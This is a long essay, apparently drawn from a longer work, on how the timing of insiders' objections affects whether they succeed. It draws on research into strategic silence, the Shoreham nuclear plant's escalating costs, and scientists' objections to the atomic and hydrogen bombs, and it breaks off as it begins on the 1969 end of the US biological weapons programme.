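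The closest factor to commitment in their theory is how much the organization depends on the wrongdoing, and they expect whistleblowers to have less success where that dependence is high. Dependence often grows, as when a company builds its sales around an unsafe product, but it can be high from the first day if the company has nothing else to sell. Someone who reports a minor practice after ten years may therefore have a better chance of success than someone who objects to the company's only product in the first month.

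The way employees raise a concern may put early objections at a further disadvantage. According to Brooks and colleagues, informal routes, such as a chat with a manager in the corridor, can seem safer and quicker than formal ones, which leave a record and take time to arrange. But informality also lets managers decide for themselves whether to respond. Brooks and colleagues cite research by Karen Harlos in which complaints about injustice at work went unheeded through both kinds of route, with informal routes particularly prone to failure. If employees raise a concern informally first and file a formal complaint only later, the late objection has an advantage because of its route rather than its timing.

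### Waiting for a suitable moment

Parke, Tangirala and colleagues (2022), in *How strategic silence enables employee voice to be valued and rewarded*, define strategic silence as intentionally withholding ideas or concerns that would be untimely. They collected real examples in a qualitative study, then ran two field surveys and a preregistered online experiment. Managers thought employees who practised strategic silence made higher-quality contributions, and gave them better evaluations and more rewards.

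Knowledge at Wharton's *How Strategic Silence Helps Employees* describes employees who wait to raise an issue until it is relevant to the manager's current goals, until they have enough data or a possible solution, and until the manager is neither too busy nor in a bad mood.

Whether an objection is early depends on what the organization has already committed to, not on whether the moment suits the people in the conversation. Suppose an engineer has doubts in January about a supplier whose contract the company will sign in March. If she spends two weeks collecting test results and speaks in February, she has chosen a suitable moment and is still early. If she waits until April because her manager is busy with the annual budget, he may be relaxed and attentive, but the contract will already bind the company.

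A late objection can also be well timed. When a supplier's contract comes up for renewal, the manager has to think about the supplier again, so an objection that was a distraction the year before is now relevant to his work. Such a renewal is a reopened decision, a later point at which continuing requires a new choice. Li and Tangirala's 2022 research, which Rosen summarizes, suggests that teams benefited more from people pointing out problems just after an outside shock, such as a pandemic, and more from new ideas once they had recovered.

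The best time for an employee to object may not be the best time for the organization. Suppose stopping a project now would save 10 million, and stopping it after the contract is signed would save 4 million. An employee who objects now has a 30% chance of success, and one who waits until after the signing has a 60% chance. Objecting now saves 3 million on average, while waiting saves 2.4 million. Waiting doubles the employee's chance of success and probably improves her evaluation, but it leaves the company worse off. If stopping after the signing still saved 6 million, waiting would save 3.6 million on average and be better for both.

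Parke asks whether strategic silence delays solutions and costs companies more in the long run. He and his colleagues studied silence about work tasks, and he warns that their results do not cover social issues such as discrimination. The results may also not apply to objections that a project is immoral, since a manager who values a well-timed suggestion about a task may not welcome a moral objection at any time.

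An employee could object early and then again when the manager is more receptive, but an early refusal may discourage her. Nieberle and Fladerer describe a 2019 study by King and colleagues in which employees whose suggestions a manager had turned down were inclined to speak up again only if the manager explained the refusal sensitively. Managers may also tire of a repeated objection. Nieberle and Fladerer raise the possibility that managers respond less positively to frequent speakers than to people who rarely speak, and they see Parke and colleagues' results as initial support.

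## The Shoreham nuclear plant and the ways an organization becomes bound to a project

A manager can accept an objection and still be unable to act on it, because other people have come to depend on the project. A well-known example is Shoreham, a nuclear power plant on the north shore of Long Island, New York. The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO), a private utility, announced the plant in the 1960s, spent $5.6 billion on it, and abandoned it in 1989 before supplying any commercial power from it. Ross and Staw (1993) studied the case in *Organizational Escalation and Exit* because almost all research on escalation, which began with Staw's 1976 experiment, had concerned individuals rather than organizations.

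### How the cost grew

Most of the figures below come from the New York State Comptroller's *Long Island Power Authority Staff Study* (1996). The 1977 estimate comes from News 12's *Power of the People*.

| Date | Stage | Cost | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1965 | LILCO proposes the plant | $65–75 million | not stated |
| 1967 | LILCO chooses a 540-megawatt reactor | $124 million | 1973 |
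| 1969 | LILCO enlarges the reactor to 820 megawatts | $217 million | 1975 |
| 1973 | LILCO gets a permit and starts building | $560 million | 1977 |
| 1977 | Construction continues | over $1 billion | 1980 |
| 1983–85 | LILCO finishes the plant and tests it at low power | $5.6 billion (final) | |

The larger reactor accounts for roughly two thirds of the cost increase by 1969, since 820 megawatts would have cost about $188 million at the 1967 cost per megawatt. After that, the cost rose 26-fold while the reactor stayed the same size. Some of this was general inflation, and $2 billion of the final figure was the cost of borrowing. LILCO blamed most of the rest on federal safety rules that kept changing during construction.

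Shoreham's cost estimate had grown about eightfold before LILCO had permission to build. An employee who wanted to object to the cost therefore had good evidence by 1973, when most of the money was still unspent.

### What tied LILCO to the plant

LILCO's later promises about the schedule probably mattered more than its first public promise, the announcement of the plant. The company kept asking the state's Public Service Commission, which sets electricity prices, for higher rates to pay for construction. If it had admitted that the plant was years from completion, it might have lost the income it needed to keep building.

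In December 1988 a jury found that LILCO and a former president, Wilfred Uhl, had lied to the commission three times about the plant's completion date (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1988). The trial judge overturned the verdict, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld his judgment for different reasons (*County of Suffolk v. Long Island Lighting Company*, 1990). Whether or not anyone lied, the company had a strong motive to keep its forecasts optimistic.

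Once construction began in 1973, people outside the company came to depend on the plant. Kenneth McCallion, a lawyer who sued LILCO on behalf of Suffolk County, where the plant stood, recalled in WUNC's *Sandy Reveals Long Island Utility's 'Boondoggle' Past* (2012) that the building trades were upset that work might stop. He also reported a rumour among them that they never wanted the work to finish.

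The local school district, Shoreham-Wading River Central, took LILCO's side against the county in *Long Island Lighting Co. v. County of Suffolk* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York, 1986). In April 1990, months after LILCO had agreed to give up the plant, the district and Scientists and Engineers for Secure Energy were still petitioning federal regulators in their *Fifth Supplement to the Section 2.206 Request* (1990). The district probably feared losing tax revenue. Local authorities were already taxing LILCO's property heavily in 1976, nine years before the plant produced any power, even in a test.

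Construction also creates careers that depend on the project. A utility building its first reactor needs nuclear engineers, managers and licensing staff, and its executives ask these same people whether the project is sound. This is harder to document at Shoreham than the financial commitment, but LILCO did plan a larger nuclear business, proposing two more reactors at nearby Jamesport in 1973.

LILCO abandoned the Jamesport site in 1980, before starting construction there, but continued with Shoreham, which it was already building and which faced much the same opposition. This suggests that construction was an important commitment point, though LILCO may also have dropped Jamesport so that it could afford to finish Shoreham.

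By the mid-1980s LILCO's survival was at stake. It had borrowed billions for a plant that earned nothing, and in December 1985 the commission ruled that mismanagement had caused $1.4 billion of the cost and that shareholders, not customers, had to bear it. Shareholders went five years without a dividend.

A company in this position can have good reason to continue a bad project. Suppose it owes 4 billion and its other assets are worth 3 billion. If it stops, its creditors take everything and its shareholders get nothing. If it borrows another 500 million, it has a 10% chance of opening a plant worth 3 billion. This is a poor investment, because it returns only 300 million on average. But if the plant opens, the company has 6 billion in assets and 4.5 billion in debts, leaving 1.5 billion for the shareholders. They gain 150 million on average and have nothing left to lose, so a manager acting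 for them would continue even without a sunk-cost effect.

LILCO made stopping still more expensive in August 1985, when it tested the reactor at up to 5% of its capacity and made parts of the plant radioactive. Managers thought the plant would probably get a full licence and that waiting would only add to the cost. Dismantling the plant later cost $181.5 million, and disposing of the contaminated fuel cost another $115 million. Much of this spending would have been unnecessary if LILCO had stopped before the test. In July 1985, an objector could have saved a large sum by asking only for a delay to the test, without proving that the whole plant was a mistake.

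Ross and Staw found that Shoreham supported a "temporal" model of escalation, in which different forces keep a project going at different stages. The timing of an objection therefore matters for reasons beyond how much has already been spent. In 1967 objectors had to persuade LILCO's managers. By 1985 they also needed an answer for its lenders, its shareholders, the unions and the school district.

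### Creating lock-in deliberately

LILCO seems to have become trapped largely by accident. Franklin Spinney, a Pentagon analyst, argued in *Defense Power Games* (1990) that military planners create similar traps on purpose, using two practices that work together.

"Front loading" means starting a programme with a small sum while understating what it will cost later. Planners can do this by assuming that future budgets will grow faster than past ones, that running costs will grow slowly, and that each weapon will get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. Complicated weapons are especially suited to front loading, because nobody can be sure early on what they will cost or how well they will work.

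"Political engineering" means spreading a programme's jobs and contracts over as many congressional districts as possible, so that members of Congress will defend it once its true cost becomes clear. Complicated weapons make this easier because they need more subcontractors. In July 1989, when some members of Congress were trying to cancel the B-2 stealth bomber, its manufacturer Northrop released figures on the jobs and profits at risk in 46 states and 383 of the 435 congressional districts.

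If Spinney is right, planners can weaken both early and late objections. Front loading hides the best evidence against a programme while it is still easy to stop, and political engineering makes the programme hard to stop by the time the evidence comes out. This is a version of the Collingridge dilemma in which planners deliberately create some of the early ignorance. An insider who knows the real cost estimates is then especially valuable, because Congress would otherwise learn them too late.

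Spinney's evidence that planners do this deliberately includes Navy Secretary John Lehman's remark in December 1982 that it was "too late" to stop the navy's expansion to 600 ships because "we front-loaded the budget". At the time, most of the money had not been spent and the 600-ship fleet did not yet exist.

Lehman was wrong. The administration's plan assumed a defence budget of $401 billion in 1987, but Congress provided $286 billion. By 1990 the Pentagon was planning for 488 ships. Members of Congress had other constituents who wanted the money. Contracts in many districts may protect individual programmes better than they protect a whole build-up. Spinney counts only one major weapons programme cancelled between 1983 and 1987, an anti-aircraft gun that performed badly.

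POGO's *Sleepwalking Into Nuclear Arms Race With Russia* applies the same argument to the plan to modernize US nuclear forces and calls the trillion-dollar cost estimate a typical understatement. It warns that the money was only beginning to reach hundreds of districts. On this view, the spread of subcontracts marks the point of commitment, which can come long after the first budget vote.

### How LILCO got out

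In 1983 Suffolk County withdrew from planning for an evacuation of the area around Shoreham. Federal regulators required an evacuation plan before they would grant a full licence, but they eventually approved LILCO's own plan without the county's participation. Opposition grew after a hurricane in September 1985 left many LILCO customers without power, and again after the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986. That July the state legislature created the Long Island Power Authority, a public body that could close the plant and buy LILCO, if necessary by compulsory purchase.

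The authority made three bids for LILCO's shares in the spring of 1988, and the company's board rejected them all. Governor Mario Cuomo negotiated a settlement instead. LILCO agreed never to operate Shoreham and to hand it over to the authority. In return, it got a series of rate increases large enough to restore its finances and a way to resolve some of the lawsuits against it.

The settlement shifted the cost of stopping to LILCO's customers without reducing it. They became responsible for $4.2 billion of the plant's cost over 40 years, and in 1994 the average household paid an extra $424. This allowed LILCO to abandon Shoreham and survive. Its board and shareholders approved the settlement in June 1989, two months after federal regulators had licensed the plant to run at full power. The project could therefore still be stopped even when the plant was ready to run and LILCO had almost nothing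 left to pay before using it.

Researchers have suggested several ways to make withdrawal easier. Much of the research on failing computer projects, including Keil and Robey's 1999 study, comes from surveys, case studies and published accounts, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Cutting Your Losses*. This evidence can show what usually accompanies a withdrawal but not always what caused it. The evidence from Shoreham has the same limitation because several things changed there at once.

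Replacing the managers is a common suggestion, but *The psychology of project termination* (Meyer, 2013) treats it as only a partial remedy. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, 1989), a field test within an organization, found conditional support for giving later decisions to someone other than the person who made the first one.

New management was not enough to make LILCO abandon Shoreham. William Catacosinos became the company's chairman in 1984 and had no need to defend the decision to build, but LILCO still ran the low-power test the next year and rejected the takeover bids in 1988. He may have been more willing to negotiate than his predecessors, but he had inherited their debts and gave up the plant only when the state offered a way to pay them.

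Outside review also had mixed effects. The commission's ruling on the $1.4 billion exposed mismanagement but weakened LILCO's finances, which may have made completion seem more necessary. Outside studies of a public takeover helped more because they examined an alternative. One study in June 1986 estimated that a takeover could save customers about $3 billion over 15 years, although LILCO's own study predicted higher bills. Reviews are probably most useful when whoever receives the findings is free to act on them, as President Nixon was after the 1969 policy review of biological weapons.

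Another suggestion is to let managers stop a project without ruining their careers or admitting that they were wrong. The settlement let LILCO say that regulators had found the plant fit to operate and that the company was closing it at the state's request. But Dunegan and colleagues found no support for the related idea that lowering the risks of failure reduces escalation. The money seems to explain LILCO's decision to close Shoreham better, since an excuse would not have paid the company's creditors.

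In a 1992 experiment, Simonson and Staw asked people to set minimum targets in advance and to reconsider the project if it missed them. Meyer reports that this reduced escalation more than anything else they tested. LILCO apparently never tried it. A stricter version is an advance pause condition, a rule agreed beforehand that work will stop if a stated result or event occurs. If LILCO had agreed in 1967 to stop if the estimated cost per megawatt doubled, the rule would have stopped the project before construction began, because the 1973 estimate was almost three times the original. Meyer also recommends that managers calculate the cost of withdrawal before they start and at each major review. At Shoreham this might have drawn attention to the cost of contaminating the reactor.

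### Objections from inside

The people who stopped Shoreham were mostly outsiders, namely county and state politicians, residents and customers. Some engineers at the plant had doubts and, according to WUNC, said they would move away if it ever opened. Such a remark is an objection only if it reaches someone who can act on it.

The earliest formal complaint on record came from W. Gordon Dick, who had been a manager at Shoreham for Stone & Webster, an engineering contractor, from about 1979 to 1984. In January 1985 he raised concerns about electrical equipment with federal regulators. They inspected it and told him in July that they could not substantiate his allegations, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1990) later explained to a congressman. They also said many of his complaints concerned business practices, which were a matter for the state. He later declined their request for more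 specific information.

Dick and a fellow manager, John Daly, gave Suffolk County information only after the county had sued LILCO for fraud in March 1987. In July 1988 they brought their own suit, alleging that LILCO had lied about the state of construction. The courts dismissed their suit because it largely repeated the county's public allegations, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *U.S. ex rel. Dick v. Long Island Lighting Co* (1990).

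Dick's first complaint came 12 years after construction began and seven months before the low-power test, so whether it was early or late depends on which date is used. The complaint failed, but it is weak evidence about the effect of timing because he had already left the plant, regulators found his evidence insufficient, and he does not seem to have asked them to cancel the project.

No insider is known to have objected before construction began in 1973. LILCO's engineers may have objected in meetings or memos that never became public, or they may have kept quiet. Fear is a plausible reason for silence in later years. McCallion said one of his witnesses, afraid of people whose livelihoods depended on the plant, moved to Alaska and would testify only by videotape.

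## Scientists' objections to the atomic bomb in 1945 and the hydrogen bomb in 1949

Shoreham has no example of an insider who objected before construction began, but the American nuclear weapons programme has well-documented objections from both before and after a commitment. Scientists objected unsuccessfully to the atomic attack on Japan when the first bombs were nearly ready, and to the hydrogen bomb when nobody yet knew how to build one.

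The objectors came from the same small community, but only a few, including the physicist Leo Szilard, objected both times. The chemist Glenn Seaborg helped write the main objection of 1945 but would not oppose the hydrogen bomb. The physicist Eugene Wigner signed Szilard's petition in 1945 but leaned towards building the hydrogen bomb. Most of the leading figures changed sides at least once, according to *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), the main source for the history of the hydrogen bomb below.

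### Objections to the atomic bomb

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the atomic bomb, because he wanted the Allies to be able to deter Hitler from using one. Late in 1944 it became clear that Germany had abandoned its project. As Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account*, he asked the senior British scientist, James Chadwick, for permission to leave. The laboratory's intelligence chief responded with a thick file of allegations that Rotblat planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat showed that agents had invented much of it, and the chief conceded that the file was worthless, but he still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

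Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. Rotblat did not ask anyone to stop the work, and he thought nobody could expect General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, to treat Germany's defeat as a reason to end it. His departure might still have influenced his colleagues if they had known why he left.

Rotblat also explains why others stayed. The most common reason he heard was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct. These scientists thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the first test. Others wanted to wait until the war was over, because the bomb might save American lives by ending it quickly. A third group agreed the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work. If he remembered this correctly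 some forty years later, many of the people who might have objected in 1944 deliberately put it off.

The scientists in Chicago had little chance to object before the government's advisers reached their decision. On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on atomic policy, concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). The physicist Arthur Compton soon reported the decision to the bomb project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. Seven people there, led by the physicist James Franck, finished their reply on 11 June, and Franck took it to Washington the next day.

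Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, asked the government to reveal the bomb by exploding it in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. They accepted that the United States might then use it against Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum. They worried mainly about the period after the war. They expected a surprise attack to start an arms race and make other countries distrust any American proposal for international control. If international control was unlikely, they wanted to postpone even the demonstration, so that the United States could extend its lead before other countries started to compete.

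Franck and his colleagues also expected a sunk-cost argument, that Congress and the public would demand a return on the money spent. The atomic bomb had cost at least $1.8 billion, judging by a later comparison by McMahon, the senator who chaired Congress's atomic energy committee. He wrote that a hydrogen bomb would cost $200 million or $300 million to develop, less than a sixth of the cost of the wartime project. Franck and his colleagues answered that Americans already accepted having large stocks of poison gas that the country did not use. They added that the factories could produce power and radioactive materials in peacetime, so much of the investment would keep its value.

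On 21 June the Interim Committee reconsidered and reaffirmed its advice, according to Wikipedia's article on the Franck Report. The Franck Report correctly estimated that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

Szilard had meanwhile failed to persuade James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state, and turned to a petition. His draft of 3 July, which Mitchell quotes in *The First Nuclear Protest*, asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs in the current phase of the war. In the milder final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), he and 69 others asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh his moral responsibilities before deciding.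 They dated it 17 July, the day after the first successful test.

In his covering letter for the earlier draft, *Petition Request from Szilard to Edward Teller* (1945), Szilard wrote that the president might decide largely on expediency. He kept the petition purely moral because he thought a short document could not analyse the post-war situation properly. He therefore left out the considerations he thought most likely to settle the matter. The omission made no difference, because neither Truman nor the secretary of war saw the petition before the attack on Hiroshima, according to the museum's introduction to the *Szilard Petition*. Army files contain two later lists that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and give the dates when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition online, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate.

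The objections to using the atomic bomb came late if the government committed itself when it built the factories. The Franck Report also came ten days after the Interim Committee's first recommendation, too late to influence it. But the failure of these objections is weak evidence of a sunk-cost effect. The objectors wanted to change how the government used the bomb, not to close the factories, so the government could have agreed without giving up most of its investment. The hope of ending the war quickly would have been a strong reason to use the bomb even if it had cost nothing to build.

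### How far the hydrogen bomb had gone

A hydrogen bomb, which scientists then called the "Super", uses an atomic bomb to set off the fusion of deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen. Its power has no upper limit, because designers can always add more deuterium. The 1940s design probably also needed tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen made in reactors, and the neutrons used to make tritium could not also be used to make plutonium for atomic bombs.

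Physicists discussed the hydrogen bomb in 1942, and insiders first objected to it in September 1945. A panel of Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, advised against developing it. Compton wrote that they would "prefer defeat in war" to a victory won through the human disaster the weapon would cause.

Los Alamos continued to study the Super on a small scale, and the earliest objectors to the hydrogen bomb later changed their minds. After talks on international control failed in 1946, Fermi urged the government to resume work, and Oppenheimer uneasily supported him. Compton had also reversed his position by 1948.

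Very little work followed. Edward Teller, the physicist who was the weapon's most persistent advocate, recalled that only three senior physicists worked on it between 1947 and 1949. One spent eight months on it, Teller about two months and the third one month, while two or three assistants did calculations for a year. The United States had no workable design and had not built the reactors needed to make tritium in large quantities. Truman may not have known about the project. Objections made in 1949 therefore came early in the project by almost any measure except the time since research began.

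### The advice against a crash programme

On 5 October 1949, less than two weeks after Truman announced the Soviet atomic test, Lewis Strauss proposed an effort to develop the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super, comparable to the wartime atomic bomb project. Strauss was one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons. The commission consulted its General Advisory Committee, nine part-time advisers from science and industry chaired by Oppenheimer. Eight of them met from 28 to 30 October and questioned diplomats, intelligence staff and senior military officers.

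The General Advisory Committee (1949) told the commission that none of the eight would endorse a high-priority programme. They did recommend other work on nuclear weapons, which included making more material for atomic bombs, developing atomic weapons for battlefield use and continuing work on the "booster", an atomic bomb with a little fusion fuel added. They doubted the Super partly on technical grounds. Only a full test could show whether a design worked, several tests might be necessary, and nobody could say whether the weapon would destroy a given area more cheaply than atomic bombs would. Still, they gave a determined effort a better than even chance of success within five years, so their objection did not depend on the bomb being impossible.

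Their main objection was that the Super would be useful chiefly for killing civilians on an enormous scale. Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted the United States to promise never to build it. They argued that an American Super would not deter the Soviet Union from making its own, and that the United States could retaliate against a Soviet attack about as effectively with its existing atomic bombs as with the Super. They also saw a chance to set an example by limiting how destructive war could become.

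Fermi and Isidor Rabi, the other two, called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" but proposed a conditional renunciation, in which the United States would invite other countries to join it in pledging not to develop such weapons. They thought existing instruments would very probably detect another country's test, even without inspectors.

The commissioners were also divided. Their chairman, Lilienthal (1949), in *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, sent Truman their views on 9 November.

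| Advisers | Recommendation | Response to the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Six committee members | Promise never to build the Super | Rely on atomic bombs if it builds one |
| Fermi and Rabi | Renounce the Super if others do | Invite it to join a pledge, and watch for tests |
| Commissioners Lilienthal, Pike and Smyth | Decide against the Super for now, and say so publicly | Smyth would offer new talks and might review the decision if they failed |
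| Commissioners Dean and Strauss | Do not renounce the Super | Seek controls through secret talks, and build it if they fail and the military agrees |

Smyth thought a decision not to build the Super would be easier to reverse than one to go ahead at full speed. This resembles Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to undo. But Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, warned that if the president publicly renounced the weapon and later changed his mind during a crisis, the Soviet Union might take the reversal as a sign of hostile intent. A public promise not to do something can thus be a commitment point too. A quiet decision to wait would have been easier to reverse, but the committee wanted a public statement because a secret decision would set no example.

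### What a foreign rival does to an early objection

The Soviet test gave advocates of the hydrogen bomb both their reason for a crash programme and their best answer to the objectors. Stopping a project usually prevents the harm it would have done, but if a rival may build the same thing, it does so only to the extent that the rival also holds back.

Suppose that the outcome is 40 units worse if both the United States and the Soviet Union have the weapon than if neither does, and 100 units worse if only the Soviet Union has it. Suppose also that the Soviet Union will certainly build it if the United States does. If the United States builds it, the outcome is then 40 units worse than if neither country had it. If the United States abstains and the Soviet Union builds it anyway with probability p, the outcome is 100p units worse on average. The United States should abstain only if p is below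 40%.

The advisers disagreed about both numbers. Oppenheimer thought p was low. He told the physicist Luis Alvarez over lunch that the Soviet Union would build the bomb if and only if the United States did. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) replied that American restraint would not prevent others from developing it, and they called sole Soviet possession "intolerable". The committee's majority thought sole Soviet possession would be less dangerous, because the United States would still have its atomic bombs. If it were only 50 units worse than no country having the weapon, abstaining would be better as long as p stayed below 80%.

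This calculation does not include the money already spent. Competition with a rival can make a project hard to stop even before the organization has committed anything to it, and staff of competing AI companies face the same difficulty. Objections sometimes succeed despite a rival. In 1969, for example, President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for a Soviet promise to do the same.

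Fermi and Rabi's proposal would have reduced the risk of being wrong about p. If the United States detected a Soviet test and then built its own Super, the Soviet Union would be the only country with the weapon for a few years at most. McMahon saw little use in finding out that the Soviet Union nearly had the weapon if the United States was by then too far behind to catch up. He also objected to relying on a "mere paper pledge" after the United States had insisted for three years that atomic weapons required inspection. The proposal meant accepting the risk of a few years of Soviet monopoly, which few people in the government were willing to do.

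### Rival advisers, military demand and secrecy

The advocates started lobbying before the committee met. Strauss's memorandum reached Truman within days, and on 10 October Lawrence and Alvarez warned McMahon that the Soviet Union might be ahead. Lawrence had won a Nobel Prize and ran a major laboratory, so the president faced a split among scientists rather than one between scientists and generals. Compton's brother Karl, who chaired the Defense Department's research board, wrote to Truman in favour of the bomb on the day the commissioners sent their divided advice. The committee's members had gone home after their October meeting, which Rabi later regretted, though he also complained that the scientists on the other side had broken the rules by lobbying. Oppenheimer lobbied too, but he dropped a plan to appeal directly to Truman after failing to convince the secretary of state, Dean Acheson,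 who asked an associate how one could "persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm 'by example'".

The military showed little interest in the hydrogen bomb at first. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the committee in October that the weapon's main value would be "psychological", and in mid-November a Pentagon official admitted that analysts had not thought deeply about how to use it. But on 23 November the Joint Chiefs formally recommended finding out whether it would work. In January they sent a longer case, which Truman thought "made a lot of sense". The military had moved from mild interest to a firm position in three months, although the country had spent almost nothing more on the weapon.

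Secrecy particularly hurt the objectors. The committee had asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement, and Conant thought that whether a decision lasted would depend on how the country saw the moral issue. After the *Washington Post* reported on the Super on 18 November, Truman barred government employees and scientific advisers from discussing it in public. Others could still speak, and Arthur Compton and the chemist Harold Urey publicly supported the bomb.

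Several opponents later said that they lost the argument because of secrecy. Polls only partly support this claim. Around the time of Truman's announcement, 73% of Americans supported his decision and 18% opposed it, but they were almost evenly divided on whether to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union first. By March, 68% wanted to try for international control before proceeding, although more than 60% expected the attempt to fail. A public debate might have won support for Fermi and Rabi's proposal, but probably not for an unconditional promise.

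The committee's record also weakened its case. Its members had endorsed slow work on the Super since 1947, and on 21 October Oppenheimer wrote that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". Nine days later he signed the majority's statement that it should never be built. He later credited Conant with changing his mind and suggested that following Conant had been a mistake. Galison and Bernstein note that the members never explained how they could support slow development and then oppose the weapon altogether once others wanted to develop it faster.

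### Truman's decision

Truman asked Acheson, Lilienthal and the defence secretary, Louis Johnson, to advise him. Johnson favoured the bomb and Lilienthal opposed it, which left Acheson with the deciding vote. By late January 1950 the opposition was shrinking. Smyth hinted that he might now support the weapon, and Pike said he did not know what his own views were. On 31 January the three advisers, including a reluctant Lilienthal, recommended that the project go ahead at least as far as a test. Truman approved the recommendation that day in a seven-minute meeting with them.

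In the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman directed the Atomic Energy Commission to "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. Lilienthal had suggested the reference to continuing, which was accurate but made a major new effort look like the next step in an old one.

Acheson had wanted the recommendation to postpone any decision on production, but gave way when Johnson objected. The three advisers also asked for a wider policy review. According to the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, one question for the review was whether a programme to find out if the weapon was feasible would prejudge larger decisions. On 10 March, before the review had finished, Truman secretly ordered preparations for production, although nobody had yet shown that the bomb would work. He did so partly because of the discovery that Klaus Fuchs,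 a physicist who had attended a Los Alamos conference on the Super, had spied for the Soviet Union.

The objectors of 1949 had a much better hearing than those of 1945. Truman never saw Szilard's petition, so it could not have changed his mind. In 1949 the commission asked for the objectors' advice, three of its five members agreed with them, and its chairman sat on the group that reported to the president. Even so, Truman went ahead with the hydrogen bomb. Galison and Bernstein consider his decision "virtually inevitable", given his own inclinations, the mood in Congress and his respect for Acheson. The bomb's advocates also gained from speaking early, because they too could try to influence the decision while the question was open.

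Later in 1950, calculations by Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam indicated that the fusion reaction in the existing design would die out. This gave the objectors a second chance, and the advisers led by Oppenheimer recommended giving priority to atomic bombs. Strauss dismissed this as the work of people who had opposed the Super on moral grounds and were now looking for scientific ones. Their earlier moral objection had made it easier for him to discount a sound technical warning. Early in 1951, Ulam and Teller found a different design that solved the main problems. Oppenheimer, who called it "technically sweet", supported it that June. The government still cited his earlier opposition when it withdrew his security clearance in 1954.

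### Whether the committee was right

McMahon made the fullest case against the committee in a letter to Truman on 21 November 1949. He thought the committee's argument contradicted itself. If the Super could do no more than existing bombs, he argued, there was no reason to single it out, and if it was vastly more destructive, its military value could not be in doubt. He calculated that it would take about 143 atomic bombs to destroy the 1,000 square miles that one large Super might destroy. He also saw no moral difference between one large explosion and many smaller ones that did the same damage.

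The committee could answer the charge of contradiction by pointing to the small number of suitable targets. Moscow covered about 120 square miles and Leningrad about 110, so much of a very large bomb's power would fall outside any city. The physicist Lee DuBridge, one of the committee's majority, compared the weapons in December. The area destroyed grows with the two-thirds power of the energy released, so a bomb with 1,000 times the energy destroys only 100 times the area. He thought 30 atomic bombs would probably do as well as one Super against any realistic target. But he also estimated that the materials for one Super could make only eight atomic bombs. He calculated that, even after allowing for development costs, the Super would be two or three times cheaper for the area destroyed, but he considered that advantage too small to justify the weapon.

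McMahon had a stronger point about the committee's consistency over time. The commission's earlier plans had assumed a Super by about 1958, and nobody in authority had protested. He thought the Soviet test was a reason to speed up the work, but the committee responded by proposing to abandon the weapon. The members could have replied that a crash programme would be a much larger commitment than a little theoretical work, but they did not explain in their report why this justified giving up the weapon for ever.

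The physicist Herbert York, who had directed a laboratory that designed hydrogen bombs, later concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's advice had been basically correct. He stressed that the committee had considered a Soviet Super entirely possible and had explained why it would not be decisive.

Both sides misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would develop a hydrogen bomb. McMahon warned that Stalin might have one within three years, while the committee's majority thought the Soviet Union might not have one within a decade. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1952 and the Soviet Union in 1955, according to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*.

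These dates allow a rough test of York's view. The United States went from Truman's decision to a test in less than three years. If it had waited for the Soviet test of 1955 and then worked at the same speed, it would have had its own hydrogen bomb by about 1958. It might have started sooner, because in 1953 the Soviet Union exploded a weaker bomb that got part of its energy from fusion. Until then it would have relied on a large stock of atomic bombs. The committee expected these to be enough, while the Joint Chiefs thought that even a temporary Soviet monopoly would be intolerable. The test dates cannot settle that disagreement, because it depends on what Soviet leaders would have done with a monopoly and on whether they would have pursued the weapon as quickly without an American programme to match.

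## The ending of the US biological weapons programme in 1969

In October 1969 President Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, recommended that the United States give up biological weapons. Nixon announced five weeks later that it would. DuBridge, a physicist, had been one of the eight advisers who failed to stop the hydrogen bomb in October 1949. The biological weapons programme was much further along than the hydrogen bomb had been then. It was more than 25 years old and had laboratories, a factory, trained staff and filled munitions. The objections of 1969 therefore came long after the programme was funded, built and ready, and their success is the strongest evidence against a simple rule that late objections fail.

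### What the programme had built

According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, the army's stockpile in the late 1960s included two lethal bacteria, anthrax and tularemia, three microbes meant only to disable people, and two toxins, which are poisons made by living things. The army had loaded these agents into bomblets and spray tanks and kept them in refrigerated bunkers and vans at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas, where it also had a production plant. Its scientists developed the weapons at Fort Detrick in Maryland.

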